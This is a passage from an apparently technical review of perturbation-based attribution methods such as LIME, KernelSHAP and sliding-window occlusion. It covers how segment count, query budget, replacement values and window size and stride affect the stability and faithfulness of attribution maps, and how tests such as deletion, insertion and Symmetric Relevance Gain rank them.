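Two theorems relate the rate R to the capacity C. By the converse theorem, which adapts a 1957 result by Jacob Wolfowitz, if R > C, the probability of naming the wrong set is at least 1 − e^(−An) for some positive constant A, so it approaches 1 as n grows with R fixed. This holds for every decoder, however much computation it uses, even when each mask is chosen using earlier outputs. By the achievability theorem, if R < C, the error probability approaches zero for a decoder that tries every possible set of k segments and keeps the one with the best least-squares fit. Both theorems describe what happens as the number of queries grows, so neither gives an exact query budget for one photograph.

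For a fixed number of relevant segments, the entropy rises slowly with resolution. Five relevant segments out of 60 take 22.4 bits to identify, and five out of 1,000 take 42.9. But if someone cuts the same image more finely, the relevant object also falls into more pieces. An object that fills 5 of 60 segments fills about 83 of 1,000, and the entropy is then about 408 bits. At an assumed half bit per query, the minimum budgets are as follows:

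| Segments d | Relevant segments k | Entropy in bits | Queries needed at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 22.4 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 42.9 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 83 | 408 | 816 |

When k grows in proportion to d, so does the entropy. For real objects, 408 bits is somewhat too high because it counts every set of 83 segments, including sets scattered across the image. A decoder restricted to sets of adjacent segments would have far fewer to choose from, but LIME and KernelSHAP do not impose this restriction.

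### Three hundred queries at rising resolution

Karakaya and Ercetin first checked the theory on a problem with 12 segments, two of which mattered, so that an exhaustive search was feasible. The exhaustive decoder began to succeed near the predicted number of queries. Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero and that some versions of LIME use, needed more queries, and ordinary least squares needed the most. With query budgets between what the exhaustive decoder needs and what these regressions need, the outputs contain enough information, but the regressions do not extract it.

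They then fixed the budget at 300 queries and used SLIC to divide a standard test photograph of an astronaut into more and more superpixels. The model was a simple function that added up the brightness inside a rectangle around the face, plus Gaussian noise. At each resolution, they estimated the scores with a ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients) and correlated the result with the known answer. The correlation stayed high while the number of superpixels was well below 150, half the budget. It fell quickly as the number approached 150 and then 300, and eventually dropped towards zero.

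This confirms that too many segments can ruin an explanation even when the model has no interactions. It is weaker evidence for the information limit, because ridge regression estimates all d coefficients, and any such regression becomes unreliable as d approaches n, as the variance formula above predicts. Each face segment also contributes less brightness as it shrinks, while the noise stays the same. A second sweep on the same photograph, with Lasso as the decoder, is closer to the theory. Lasso's correlation with the truth dropped sharply at the resolution where the entropy passed the estimated information in the outputs. That estimate includes information about the sizes of the scores as well as their location, so keeping the entropy below it is necessary for recovery but doesn't guarantee it.

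Neither sweep used a trained network, so the results do not show how quickly explanations of a real classifier get worse as the segments shrink.

### If the assumptions fail

The theory assumes a linear model, Gaussian noise and exact recovery of the relevant set. A deterministic network has no random noise, and as the noise variance σ² approaches zero, the information in one query grows without bound. Any limit must then come from what the linear surrogate cannot fit. Karakaya and Ercetin treat this misfit as Gaussian noise and say that this gives a "worst-case lower bound on capacity". But a lower bound cannot prove that recovery is impossible, because the true capacity may be higher. The converse theorem therefore holds for their noisy linear channel and is a plausible analogy for a real network.

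They also tested misfit directly by removing the noise and adding pairwise interactions to the model, using fewer queries than segments. As the interactions approached the size of the linear part, neither ridge regression nor Lasso could reduce its error rate below a certain level. A decoder that modelled the pairs explicitly might do better, but it would need many more queries because 60 segments have 1,770 pairs.

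Exact recovery is a strict standard. Someone looking at a heat map would probably accept four of the five correct superpixels, or a neighbouring one in place of the fifth. Meeting this looser standard takes fewer samples, so an explanation can remain useful at a resolution where exact recovery fails.

### What stabilised versions of LIME change

Researchers noticed the differences between LIME runs long before this theory, and several proposed ways to measure or reduce them. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, introduced two indices that compare repeated runs on the same input. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index checks whether the 95% confidence intervals for each feature's score overlap between two runs. Both range from 0 to 100. Wide intervals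 overlap easily, so the second index can be high because every run is imprecise. Visani and colleagues warn that consistent explanations may be far from what the model does.

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) adjusts the query budget automatically. It builds on the version of LIME that selects features one at a time. At each step, it tests whether the leading candidate would probably still beat the runner-up in a new sample. If not, it calculates how many masks it would need to pass the test and starts again with the larger sample. If the lead is only half as many standard errors as the test requires, it needs four times as many masks.

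In one test, Zhou and colleagues explained a network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, which gives 600 features. They ran each method 20 times on two patients and used the Jaccard index to compare the features selected in different runs. For sets of one to five top features, LIME with 1,000 samples scored between 0.17 and 0.37, and S-LIME scored between 0.78 and 1. But S-LIME could use up to 100,000 samples, 100 times as many as LIME. Zhou and colleagues write that they address only sampling variance, not uncertainty from the practitioner's design choices. The segmentation of an image is one such choice.

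*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces LIME's instability to the way it weights masks. LIME draws masks uniformly, then gives most of them so little weight that they contribute almost nothing to the fit. The GLIME-Binomial variant draws masks in proportion to their weight and counts them all equally. On 100 ImageNet photographs, LIME's top 20 superpixels had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 across random seeds even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME-Binomial gave stable results with 200 to 400.

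Ordinary LIME users may not gain as much. Tan and colleagues analyse a kernel based on Euclidean distance, in which hiding one segment reduces a mask's weight to about one ten-millionth at the default width. In the cosine kernel that Garreau and Mardaoui describe for LIME's image code, a mask that hides half the segments still has a weight of about 0.5. Under the published formula, GLIME-Binomial also hides each segment with a probability of only one in nine million at that default width. Unless the experiments scaled the width differently, nearly all of the 200 to 400 masks would have been the intact photograph, and agreement between runs would mean little. The theory also does not prove that LIME needs exponentially more samples than GLIME-Binomial. The sufficient sample size is proportional to d^9 · 2^(8d) for LIME and d^5 for GLIME-Binomial, but both are upper bounds.

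*SLICE*, by Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, focuses on superpixels whose score changes sign between runs. Its method refits the surrogate on thousands of resamples of the masks and outputs, drops any superpixel whose sign is uncertain, and leaves the dropped ones visible in later rounds. It also hides segments by blurring them instead of blacking them out, using the blur strength at which a linear surrogate fits best. Over 20 runs on each of 100 photographs and two classifiers, SLICE was significantly more consistent than LIME in both the signs and the ranking of the superpixels. The blur contributed more to this consistency than the elimination step. The choice of replacement also affected consistency in *Inpainting Insights*, where agreement between runs fell from 0.889 for standard LIME to 0.852 and 0.723 for two versions that filled the hidden superpixels with generated content.

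SLICE improved faithfulness much less than it improved consistency. Its median improvement over LIME in the area under the deletion curve was between 0.005 and 0.01, and it took about four times as long to run. SLICE also drops superpixels with uncertain scores, which may be a problem when the segments are small. If an object that the model relies on is cut into many pieces, each piece may have a score too small to distinguish from zero, and SLICE could then remove some of them.

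S-LIME, GLIME and SLICE all work with segments or features fixed beforehand. They make scores more consistent across repeated runs on one segmentation, but a different segmentation still leads to different scores. This is clearest for GLIME-Binomial, because Tan and colleagues show that it converges to the same limit as LIME. For Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector, GLIME-Binomial with the same kernel would therefore give scores that depend on the segment borders exactly as LIME's do, though it would need fewer queries to reach them.

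Run-to-run noise can also make segmentation dependence look larger than it is. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) checked for such noise in tabular data by grouping numerical values into bins and comparing the resulting change in the explanation with the change from rerunning LIME. LIME's scores changed in all six conditions, but the change exceeded the rerun noise in only two. For images, the same comparison needs repeated runs at each resolution, since finer segments usually have noisier scores.

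### Choosing a resolution for a given budget

With ten segments, 1,024 queries cover every possible mask, so the attributions do not vary between runs. But in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each of those segments contains about 5,000 pixels. One segment may include a dog's ear, part of the leash and some of the lawn, and its single score cannot show which of these the model used. With 1,000 segments, each contains about 50 pixels and can follow the outline of the ear, but 1,024 queries then provide barely more outputs than there are coefficients to estimate.

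Taking more samples allows finer segments at the same level of noise, but it does not show whether a coarse segment mixes unrelated content. Rerunning the method does not show this either, because a mixed segment gets the same score each time. Choosing the number of segments by repeatability alone therefore tends to result in too few. An image with only one segment gives a perfectly repeatable score that contains no information about which part of the image mattered.

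## How faithfulness is tested and how segments enter the test

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network's prediction, so researchers usually test faithfulness indirectly. If an attribution map ranks the parts of an input correctly, removing the top-ranked parts should change the output more than removing the others. Most of these tests remove individual pixels or time points, but LIME and KernelSHAP score segments, so the tester has to convert segment scores into scores for individual points. The conversion rule can determine which explanation scores best.

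### From segment scores to point scores

The simplest rule copies a segment's score to every point in the segment. For Shapley values this breaks the property that scores add up, because the copies in a segment S of |S| points sum to |S| times its score. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* proposes dividing by the segment's length instead:

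$$\phi_i=\frac{\phi_S}{|S|}$$

Suppose a time series has a 10-point segment that scores 0.6 and a 2-point segment that scores 0.3. Copying each segment's score to its points gives them 0.6 and 0.3, so the long segment ranks first. Dividing each score equally among the segment's points gives them 0.06 and 0.15, so the short segment ranks first. Copying ranks segments by total influence, and division ranks them by influence per point. When all segments have the same length, both rules produce the same order.

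The division spreads the influence evenly over the segment, but the method has not measured how the influence is distributed. If only one of the ten points matters, 0.06 is far too low for that point and too high for the other nine.

Pihlgren and Främling use a smooth mask, an idea they take from RISE. Their method does not hide a segment with a sharp border. It hides the centre almost completely and lets the effect fade towards the edge and slightly beyond. RISE produces such masks by enlarging a coarse grid of zeros and ones. That does not work for irregular superpixels, so Pihlgren and Främling blur each segment's outline with a Gaussian filter 10 pixels wide (one standard deviation). The score of pixel p is then

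$$w_p=\frac{\sum_s w_s\,M_s^p}{\sum_s M_s^p}$$

where w_s is the score of segment s and M_s^p is how strongly the method hides pixel p when it hides that segment. A pixel near the centre of a segment gets almost all its score from that segment, and a pixel near a border gets a mixture. With sharp borders the formula reduces to copying, so the smooth mask does not correct for segment size.

### Deletion, insertion and Symmetric Relevance Gain

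Deletion and insertion both follow the map's order from the highest score down. But an image with only its top 30% of pixels restored is the same as one that has lost its bottom 70%, so insertion amounts to removing the least influential pixels first and reading the curve backwards. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combine the two orders in the Symmetric Relevance Gain:

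$$\text{SRG}=\text{LIF}-\text{MIF}$$

LIF is the model's average output as the tester removes the least influential parts first, and MIF is the same average when the most influential parts are removed first. A good map has a high LIF and a low MIF. A random ranking has an SRG of zero on average.

SRG combines the two orders because each one alone depends heavily on the replacement. Let r be the average output when the tester removes parts in random order. A map can beat random by at most r on MIF and by at most 1 − r on LIF. If the replacement ruins the prediction almost immediately, r is close to 0, and even a perfect map can hardly beat a random one on MIF. The maximum SRG is 1 for any r.

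Blücher and colleagues ranked the same attribution methods with 40 versions of the test, which combined four superpixel counts (from 25 to 5,000), five replacements and two classifiers. MIF produced 17 different rankings and LIF produced 23. SRG produced just seven, which differed only in the order of methods that were adjacent or near the bottom. However, in *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more attribution methods and replacements and found that SRG rankings still changed with the replacement.

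Blücher and colleagues used superpixels as part of the test in this experiment, averaging each map's pixel scores within them and then removing whole superpixels. When a tester does this with segment-based explanations, the averaging leaves a map unchanged if its segments match those of the test but blurs it if the borders differ. The number of superpixels also affected the rankings. For LIF, it predicted agreement with the most common ranking better than the replacement or the classifier did, and for MIF it tied with the replacement.

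### InterpretTime and AUC Difference

Two other tests are designed for time series. InterpretTime ignores every point with a zero or negative score and ranks the rest. At a series of thresholds from 5% to 100%, it makes two altered copies of the series. One replaces the top share of the ranked points, and the other replaces the remaining bottom share. For each copy it computes the relative drop

$$\tilde S=\frac{S(X)-S(\bar X)}{S(X)}$$

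where S is the probability of the originally predicted class, X is the original series and X̄ is the altered copy. The score called AUCSE is the area under this drop as the top share grows, so higher is better. The F-score also uses the bottom copies, and is high if replacing the top points lowers the probability while replacing the bottom points has little effect. The replacement values were originally random draws from a normal distribution, and later versions add noise or averages computed from the data.

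InterpretTime ignores negative scores, so the segment borders affect which points it can replace. If two neighbouring stretches score 0.3 and −0.2 as separate segments, the test never replaces the second. If a segmenter merges them and the model has no interactions, the merged segment scores 0.1 and the test can replace both.

AUC Difference ranks points by the absolute value of their scores. *An Empirical Evaluation* uses a version in which each step replaces 4% of the series. Deletion moves from the original series to an opposite series, which is the average series of the class least like the predicted one according to the model. Insertion moves back, and AUC Difference is the insertion area minus the deletion area. It is therefore close to SRG, but with a different order and replacement. Ranking by absolute value can penalise a correct map, because a segment with a strongly negative score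 is replaced early, which may raise the output when a fall would give a better result.

The two tests can rank the same explanations differently. For the MiniRocket classifier on GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, Shapley values computed with the average training series as the replacement scored better on AUC Difference, while those computed with zeros scored better on AUCSE.

### How well the surrogate fits

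The coefficient of determination, R², measures how closely LIME's surrogate reproduces the model's outputs on masked inputs:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_z\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2}{\sum_z\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

Here g(z) is the surrogate's output for mask z, and f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. Some implementations leave out the weights π(z). A value of 1 means a perfect fit.

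| Test | What changes | Order | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The tester removes parts | Highest score first | Tester's choice |
| Insertion | The tester restores parts | Highest score first | Tester's choice |
| SRG | The tester removes parts in two separate runs | Most influential first, then least influential first | Tester's choice |
| AUCSE | The tester replaces a growing top share | Highest positive score first | Random draws or averages |
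| F-score | The tester replaces the top share and, separately, the rest | Positive scores only | Random draws or averages |
| AUC Difference | The tester deletes and restores 4% at a time | Largest absolute score first | Average of the opposite class |
| Surrogate R² | The explanation method hides random sets of segments | None | The explanation's own |

R² measures how well a linear formula fits the model for the chosen segments, but it does not test the ranking. A good fit is easier with fewer segments, so R², like agreement between runs, favours small numbers of them. If the whole image is one segment, there are only two possible masks, and a line can pass through both outputs. R² is then 1, although the map is a single flat colour.

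Telnoff and colleagues compared nine segmentations of scanned documents. The segmentation with text boxes and a single background segment had the highest R², 0.571, but also the worst deletion area, 0.359.

R² can also be too high when there are very many segments and the tester computes it on the same masks that LIME used for the fit. An unpenalised, unweighted regression on pure noise has an expected R² of d/(n − 1), where d is the number of segments and n the number of masks. With 1,000 masks, that is about 0.1 for 100 segments and 0.9 for 900. Computing R² on new masks avoids this.

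### Unequal steps and arbitrary ties

A tester who removes one whole segment per step removes very different areas. Take the two segments from before, and suppose that the model simply adds up its points, with the influence spread evenly within each segment. The output is 0.9 at the start and 0 when both segments are gone. These are the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

| Order | One segment per step | Two points per step |
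|---|---|---|
| Long segment first | 0.375 | 0.525 |
| Short segment first | 0.525 | 0.375 |

The order from copying looks better with one segment per step, but the order from division looks better with two points per step. Telnoff and colleagues remove whole regions, so one step can remove a line of text and another can remove most of the page. Pihlgren and Främling remove equal areas, about 11% of the image at a time.

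*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) also defines the general test with equal-sized steps and describes the trade-off in choosing their size. Very small steps need many runs of the model, and changing only a few pixels can mislead a classifier for reasons unrelated to those pixels' importance. Large steps give a coarse curve on which different maps are hard to tell apart.

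Steps of equal size usually end partway through a segment. With ten equal segments and steps of 4%, for example, the third step removes the last fifth of the highest-scoring segment and the first fifth of the next. Because all points in a segment have the same score under copying or division, the test needs another rule for the order in which to remove them. Pihlgren and Främling use an arbitrary but fixed order.

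The order in which the tester removes tied points can matter more than the map. Suppose the long segment's 0.6 comes entirely from two of its ten points, and the tester removes that segment first, two points at a time. The deletion area is 0.325 if the tester removes the two important points in the first step and 0.725 if in the fifth. Averaging over many inputs cancels some of this variation, but a fixed left-to-right order could still favour segmentations that tend to place events at the start of a segment. Averaging over several random orders of the tied points would be safer.

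Smooth masks leave far fewer ties. Pihlgren and Främling found that smooth masks raised the average SRG with every segmentation and attribution formula they tried. Some of that gain may come from a better order within segments. They also question whether such tests can compare different kinds of map, because people read a map of large regions differently from one that shows fine edges.

### Replacement values in the test

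Even for a linear model, how the tester alters pixels can determine which attribution method scores best. If the tester replaces pixels with zero, removing pixel i lowers the output by its coefficient times its value. Picard and colleagues prove that occlusion and RISE then give the best possible deletion score. If the tester adds uniform noise to the pixels instead, the expected change depends only on the coefficient. In their analysis, saliency maps, which score each pixel by the model's gradient, are then the best maps.

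Picard and colleagues also compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 classifier with 11 replacements. The deletion ranking varied greatly with the replacement. The insertion ranking was steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's features. Insertion may therefore be stable mainly because it gives a high score to any map that quickly makes the image resemble the training data again in those features.

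On handwritten digits, Wickstrøm and colleagues changed the replacement from uniform noise to blurring. With noise, saliency scored best, KernelSHAP came second, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network's layers, came last. With blurring, LRP came first and KernelSHAP last.

The effect of segment size also depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. Blücher and colleagues hid random superpixels and measured how much of the classifier's confidence in its original prediction remained. Confidence stayed higher with a few large superpixels when the replacement was simple, such as a mean colour, but with small superpixels when the replacement was inpainting, which fills a gap to match its surroundings. A test that removes whole segments therefore tests coarse and fine maps under different conditions, even if it hides the same total area.

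Perturbation methods have another advantage if the test replaces removed segments in the same way as the explanation. Blücher and colleagues measured this for Shapley values on 25 superpixels, using a test with a simple form of inpainting. Shapley values computed with the same inpainting had an SRG of 0.47, and those computed with a mean colour had 0.40. The mean-colour version still beat LRP, which had 0.35, so matching explains only part of the lead. A difference of 0.07 could easily decide a comparison between two segmentations.

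*An Empirical Evaluation* reports a case, with a ResNet and brightness curves of stars, where changing the replacement values reversed the ranking of the segmentations. Three segmenters that produced very uneven segments had lower F-scores than the others when the explanation used zeros and the test used Gaussian noise. The same three had the highest scores when the explanation used the average training series and the test used the global mean.

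### Replacements that work for only one class

Some replacements test the explanations of one class and barely affect the other. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, examined this with four datasets, two networks and five attribution methods. They used a degradation score that works like SRG but stops after half of the series, and they compared it between classes. For two classes, their adjusted score is

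$$\text{DS}_c=\overline{\text{DS}}-\tfrac12\,\big|\overline{\text{DS}}_1-\overline{\text{DS}}_0\big|$$

where the first term is the average over all series and the others are the averages for each class. If both classes have equally many series, this equals the score of the worse class.

Occlusion on the two-class dataset FordA, with an InceptionTime network and zeros as the replacement, had an average score of 0.205 and an adjusted score of −0.001. Baer and colleagues sampled equally from both classes, so one class must have scored about 0.41 and the other about zero. They suggest that the networks associate certain replacement values with one class. If the network associates zeros with class 0, putting zeros into a class 0 series will not change the prediction, however well the map ranks the points. A comparison of segmentations on such data therefore depends almost entirely on the scores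 from the other class.

Changing the constant helped only slightly. On FordA and FordB, a similar dataset, 0.5 often gave the best adjusted scores, but these were still close to zero. No single value worked best everywhere. Baer and colleagues recommend reporting scores by class and testing each series with several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes.

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026, *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*) had a similar problem with a network that detects floods in radar images. When they deleted regions by adding Gaussian noise, the network classified the noisy regions as water, whatever they had been before. They therefore replaced water with the average background value and background with the average water value. AUC Difference uses the same idea for time series. Using values from the other class makes the output more likely to change,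 but some of the change comes from the new evidence for that class rather than the loss of the original evidence.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To compare two segmentations, a tester should remove the same number of pixels or time points at each step for both maps, and use the same rules for scoring individual points and breaking ties. The replacement values should also be the same for both. This rules out LIME's default of filling each superpixel with its mean colour, because that colour depends on the superpixel's borders. Since no single replacement is neutral, the tester should repeat the comparison with several. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the candidates under many test settings and averaging the ranks, which makes it harder for a candidate to come out ahead because of one lucky or deliberately chosen setting.

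The two segmentations should also have the same number of segments and the same query budget. Otherwise a difference in the scores could come from the borders, the resolution or sampling noise. For example, Telnoff and colleagues compare superpixels with text boxes, which differ in number as well as position.

To choose the number of segments, a tester can compare coarse and fine segmentations using the same number of queries for each. This shows which works better with that many queries, but not whether the finer segments would be more faithful with enough queries. The coarse map may do better only because its scores are less noisy. To find out, the tester has to raise the number of queries until repeated runs agree for both segmentations.

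## How window size, stride and position change occlusion maps

Occlusion involves no random sampling, so any difference between two maps made with the same image, model and replacement value must come from the windows or the rule that turns window scores into a map.

### Window, stride and overlap

Sliding-window occlusion has two main settings. The window size w is the width of the hidden square, and the stride s is how far the square moves between one run of the model and the next. Along an axis of n pixels, the window fits into

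$$\left\lfloor\frac{n-w}{s}\right\rfloor+1$$

positions. A window of 28 pixels on an image of 224 by 224 takes 64 runs with a stride of 28, 225 runs with a stride of 14, and 38,809 runs with a stride of 1. When the stride equals the window size, the windows form an ordinary segmentation into squares. With a smaller stride they overlap, and most pixels lie in several windows with different scores.

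Programs combine these scores in different ways. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, gives each pixel the average score of all the windows that cover it. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, a 2021 paper on unrealistic perturbed images, adds the scores instead. Adding can create a pattern unrelated to the model. The default settings of xaitk-saliency's *SlidingWindow* are a window of 50 pixels and a stride of 20, so a pixel away from the edges lies in four, six or nine windows. If every window lowered the output equally, the sums for these pixels would still differ by a factor of up to 2.25. Pixels near the edge lie in fewer windows and would have even lower sums, whereas averaging would give every pixel the same score.

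Another approach assigns each score to the centre of its window and interpolates between the centres. The MATLAB function *occlusionSensitivity* produces one score per window position and can then enlarge this small map to the size of the image. Its default window is 20% of the input size and its default stride is 10%.

Studies use quite different window sizes and strides. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* uses 28-pixel windows that overlap by half on 224-by-224-pixel images. For brain scans, *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* uses non-overlapping cubes three voxels (three-dimensional pixels) wide. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) hides 50 time points of a brain-wave recording at a time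 and moves the window by 25. It presents this size as a compromise, because a long window can obscure a local pattern and a short one may barely disturb a pattern that extends over time.

### Moving the grid by half a window

Suppose a model adds up the contributions of 20 time points. Points 9 to 12 contribute 0.2 each, points 17 and 18 contribute 0.25 each, and the others contribute nothing. With non-overlapping windows of four points, starting at point 1, one window covers points 9 to 12 exactly and scores 0.8. The last window covers points 17 to 20 and scores 0.5.

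If the grid moves by two points, the border falls in the middle of the first event. The windows over points 7 to 10 and 11 to 14 now score 0.4 each. The second event still fits into one window and keeps its 0.5, so it now ranks first, although it contributes less than the first event as a whole. These are the scores around the first event:

| Windows of four points | Points 7–8 | Points 9–10 | Points 11–12 | Points 13–14 |
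|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stride 4, original grid | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Stride 4, grid moved by two points | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Stride 2, scores averaged | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Stride 2, scores added | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The shifted windows score 0.4 each only if the model is additive. If all four points of the event are necessary, both shifted windows score 0.8 and the map marks eight points as important. If any two of the four are enough, both windows score 0 and the event disappears from the map. The original grid gives 0.8 in all three cases.

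A stride of two uses the windows of both grids, so its averaged map is the mean of the two non-overlapping maps. More generally, if the stride s divides the window size w, averaging combines w/s shifted grids along each axis, apart from effects at the edges. This makes the map depend less on where the grid starts, which is much the same reason some methods shift their masks at random. Some dependence remains, since moving the stride-2 grid by one point changes the scores of points 9 to 12 from 0.6 each to 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Only a stride of one removes the choice of starting point, because it uses every position. Averaging also blurs the map, giving points 7, 8, 13 and 14 part of the score although they contribute nothing.

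### Windows smaller or larger than the object

Early users of occlusion noticed that the window size changed the map. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, tried several sizes on a photograph of an elephant. Hiding a single pixel affected the classifier, which they had not expected, and single-pixel windows highlighted the elephant's outline. Larger windows showed more clearly which parts counted as evidence for or against the class. They generally used a size of 10 pixels as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Their method fills each window with values predicted from its surroundings and gives low scores to pixels that are easy to predict, which probably contributed to the strong outlines.

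In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona and colleagues (2017) showed an image on which occlusion focused on the main subject only when the grey squares were larger. They attributed this to the network's nonlinearity, which lets pixels interact. Other researchers tried windows from 10 to 90 pixels on a photograph of a cat and preferred 35. These researchers all judged the maps by how they looked, so their results do not show which window size gave the most faithful map.

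Bansal and colleagues varied window size more systematically, first testing windows of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels on a black image of 224 by 224 pixels containing a tennis ball. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, the three smallest windows gave blank maps, presumably because the classifier could still recognize the ball from the part left visible. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the window until it was much larger than the ball.

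Geometry explains most of this growth. A window of width w overlaps an object of width o at o + w − 1 positions along one axis. If any overlap lowers the output, a map that places each score at the window's centre can mark an area o + w − 1 pixels wide, or 71 pixels for the small ball and the largest window. In an averaged map, the area can be o + 2(w − 1) pixels wide, or 123 pixels in the same case, although the scores fade towards the edges.

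No single window size works for every image, because the user does not know beforehand how large the relevant feature is. In one of Bansal and colleagues' photographs, a white fence filled so much of the picture that even a 53-pixel window barely changed the prediction. PyTorch's tutorial *Model Interpretability using Captum* uses a 45-pixel window and advises users to "choose size enough to change object appearance". This advice is reasonable for a known object, but it assumes that the model relies on that object rather than on something else in the picture.

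Small windows can also produce noisy maps, according to MathWorks' documentation and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue images. When no random sampling is involved, the likely cause is that a small window removes little evidence, so the model's reaction to the window's artificial edges makes up more of the score.

To measure the effect on real photographs, Bansal and colleagues compared maps made with a 29-pixel window with those made with windows of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels, always with a stride of 3. They used the same photographs and four classifiers as in their LIME tests. The four are two classifiers and a "robust" version of each, trained to resist small adversarial changes to pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two maps and equals 1 if they are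 identical. A second comparison changed the window by only one pixel.

| Classifier | SSIM, 29 against 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels | SSIM, 53 against 52 and 54 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Robust GoogLeNet | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

Robust training did not consistently help with large changes in window size. Map quality also varied. Bansal and colleagues measured localization error, which is how poorly a map picks out the main object. Across the larger range of window sizes, its standard deviation was more than half its mean for every classifier. For the two ordinary classifiers, it was about a quarter of the mean even when the size changed by only one pixel. Localization is a questionable test of faithfulness because a model may rely on the background, but the insertion score varied too. Its standard deviation was between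 0.08 and 0.15 across window sizes, compared with about 0.04 to 0.05 when only LIME's random seed changed. By SSIM, however, changing LIME's seed altered the maps about as much as changing the window size, or more, with values between 0.56 and 0.71.

Part of the SSIM difference between window sizes may come from how Bansal and colleagues drew the maps. They recorded only windows that fit entirely inside the image, then stretched the resulting grid of scores to 224 by 224. With a 53-pixel window, the first score belongs to a window centred about 26 pixels from the edge, but stretching moves it to the edge. This makes everything in the map about 1.3 times as large, whereas a 5-pixel window enlarges it by only about 1%. Two maps could differ even if covering the same place in the image affected the model's output most in both. The marked area around the small tennis ball would also look larger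 than the scores justify. Placing each score at the true centre of its window would avoid this.

### Window geometry in flood detection

Schlegel and Hänsch compared different shapes and replacement values for the hidden regions. Their U-Net labels each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. They trained and tested it on about 450 images of 512 by 512 pixels from eleven floods. The hidden regions were either squares 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide, with a stride of half or the full width, or SLIC superpixels of similar size.

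The network has an output for every pixel, so each window needs a single score that summarises many changes. With A for the area that the network labels as water and W for the hidden window, the score is

$$r_W=\frac{1}{|A\setminus W|}\sum_{p\in A\setminus W}\big[y_p(x)-y_p(x_{\setminus W})\big]$$

where y_p is the predicted probability of water at pixel p. A positive score means that hiding the window made the network less certain about the water elsewhere. The formula excludes pixels inside the window because their probabilities usually change most. As a result, the window size also affects which outputs the score measures. A 128-pixel window may hide most of a small lake, leaving only its remaining edge in the average. If the window covers all the predicted water, there is nothing left to average.

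Schlegel and Hänsch describe three effects of geometry on the maps:

- **Magnitude.** Larger windows gave larger scores, while squares and superpixels of similar size gave scores in the same range. The largest square covers one sixteenth of the image, 256 times the area of the smallest.
- **Mixing.** A large square over a narrow river also hides the land on both sides, and its score combines their effects. A superpixel that follows the river can give the same water a different score.
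- **Resolution.** Large squares gave coarse maps that hid small structures, especially without overlap. Overlap helped somewhat, and superpixels matched the visible shapes best.

Small windows gave finer maps but took longer. Covering an image with non-overlapping squares takes 16 runs at 128 pixels, 256 at 32 pixels and 4,096 at 8 pixels. Halving the stride raises these numbers to 49, 961 and 16,129.

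The evidence for the three effects is visual. Schlegel and Hänsch sorted the images into five groups by the amount and shape of the water and the pattern of scores, and showed two examples from each. In all the geometry comparisons, they replaced hidden pixels with the mean background value because this showed the differences between geometries most clearly. The effects may therefore be weaker with other replacements. A map that follows a river closely is easier to read than a coarse one, but does not necessarily reflect the network better.

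The numerical tests of the replacements used only 32-pixel squares, which the methods section describes as non-overlapping but the figure captions describe as overlapping. The five replacements were the lowest value in the image channel, the mean of a class, a random value typical of the surroundings, a patch from another image, and the window's own pixels in random order. One analysis plotted the scores against distance from the water's edge. The other, a deletion test on 44 images, tracked how well the predicted water still matched the labelled water.

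When the lowest value was used as the replacement, the background usually scored higher than the water, and the area under the deletion curve was generally above 0.7, a poor result. The mean background value, the random local value and the patch from another image gave broadly similar maps. With these three replacements, water supported the prediction in some groups of images and counted against it in others. The deletion curve fell early only where the map ranked water first.

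Shuffling the pixels within each window produced maps that highlighted shorelines. The deletion area for shuffling was about 0.3 in the three groups with the least water and about 0.7 in the two with the most. Schlegel and Hänsch warn that the good results may be coincidental. Shuffling a 32-pixel window that covers a narrow river and both banks mixes water with land and destroys the river's shape, while shuffling one inside a large lake only rearranges water pixels. An 8-pixel window might fit inside the river and have much less effect, so a ranking of replacements at 32 pixels may not hold at other sizes.

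### The position of the windows

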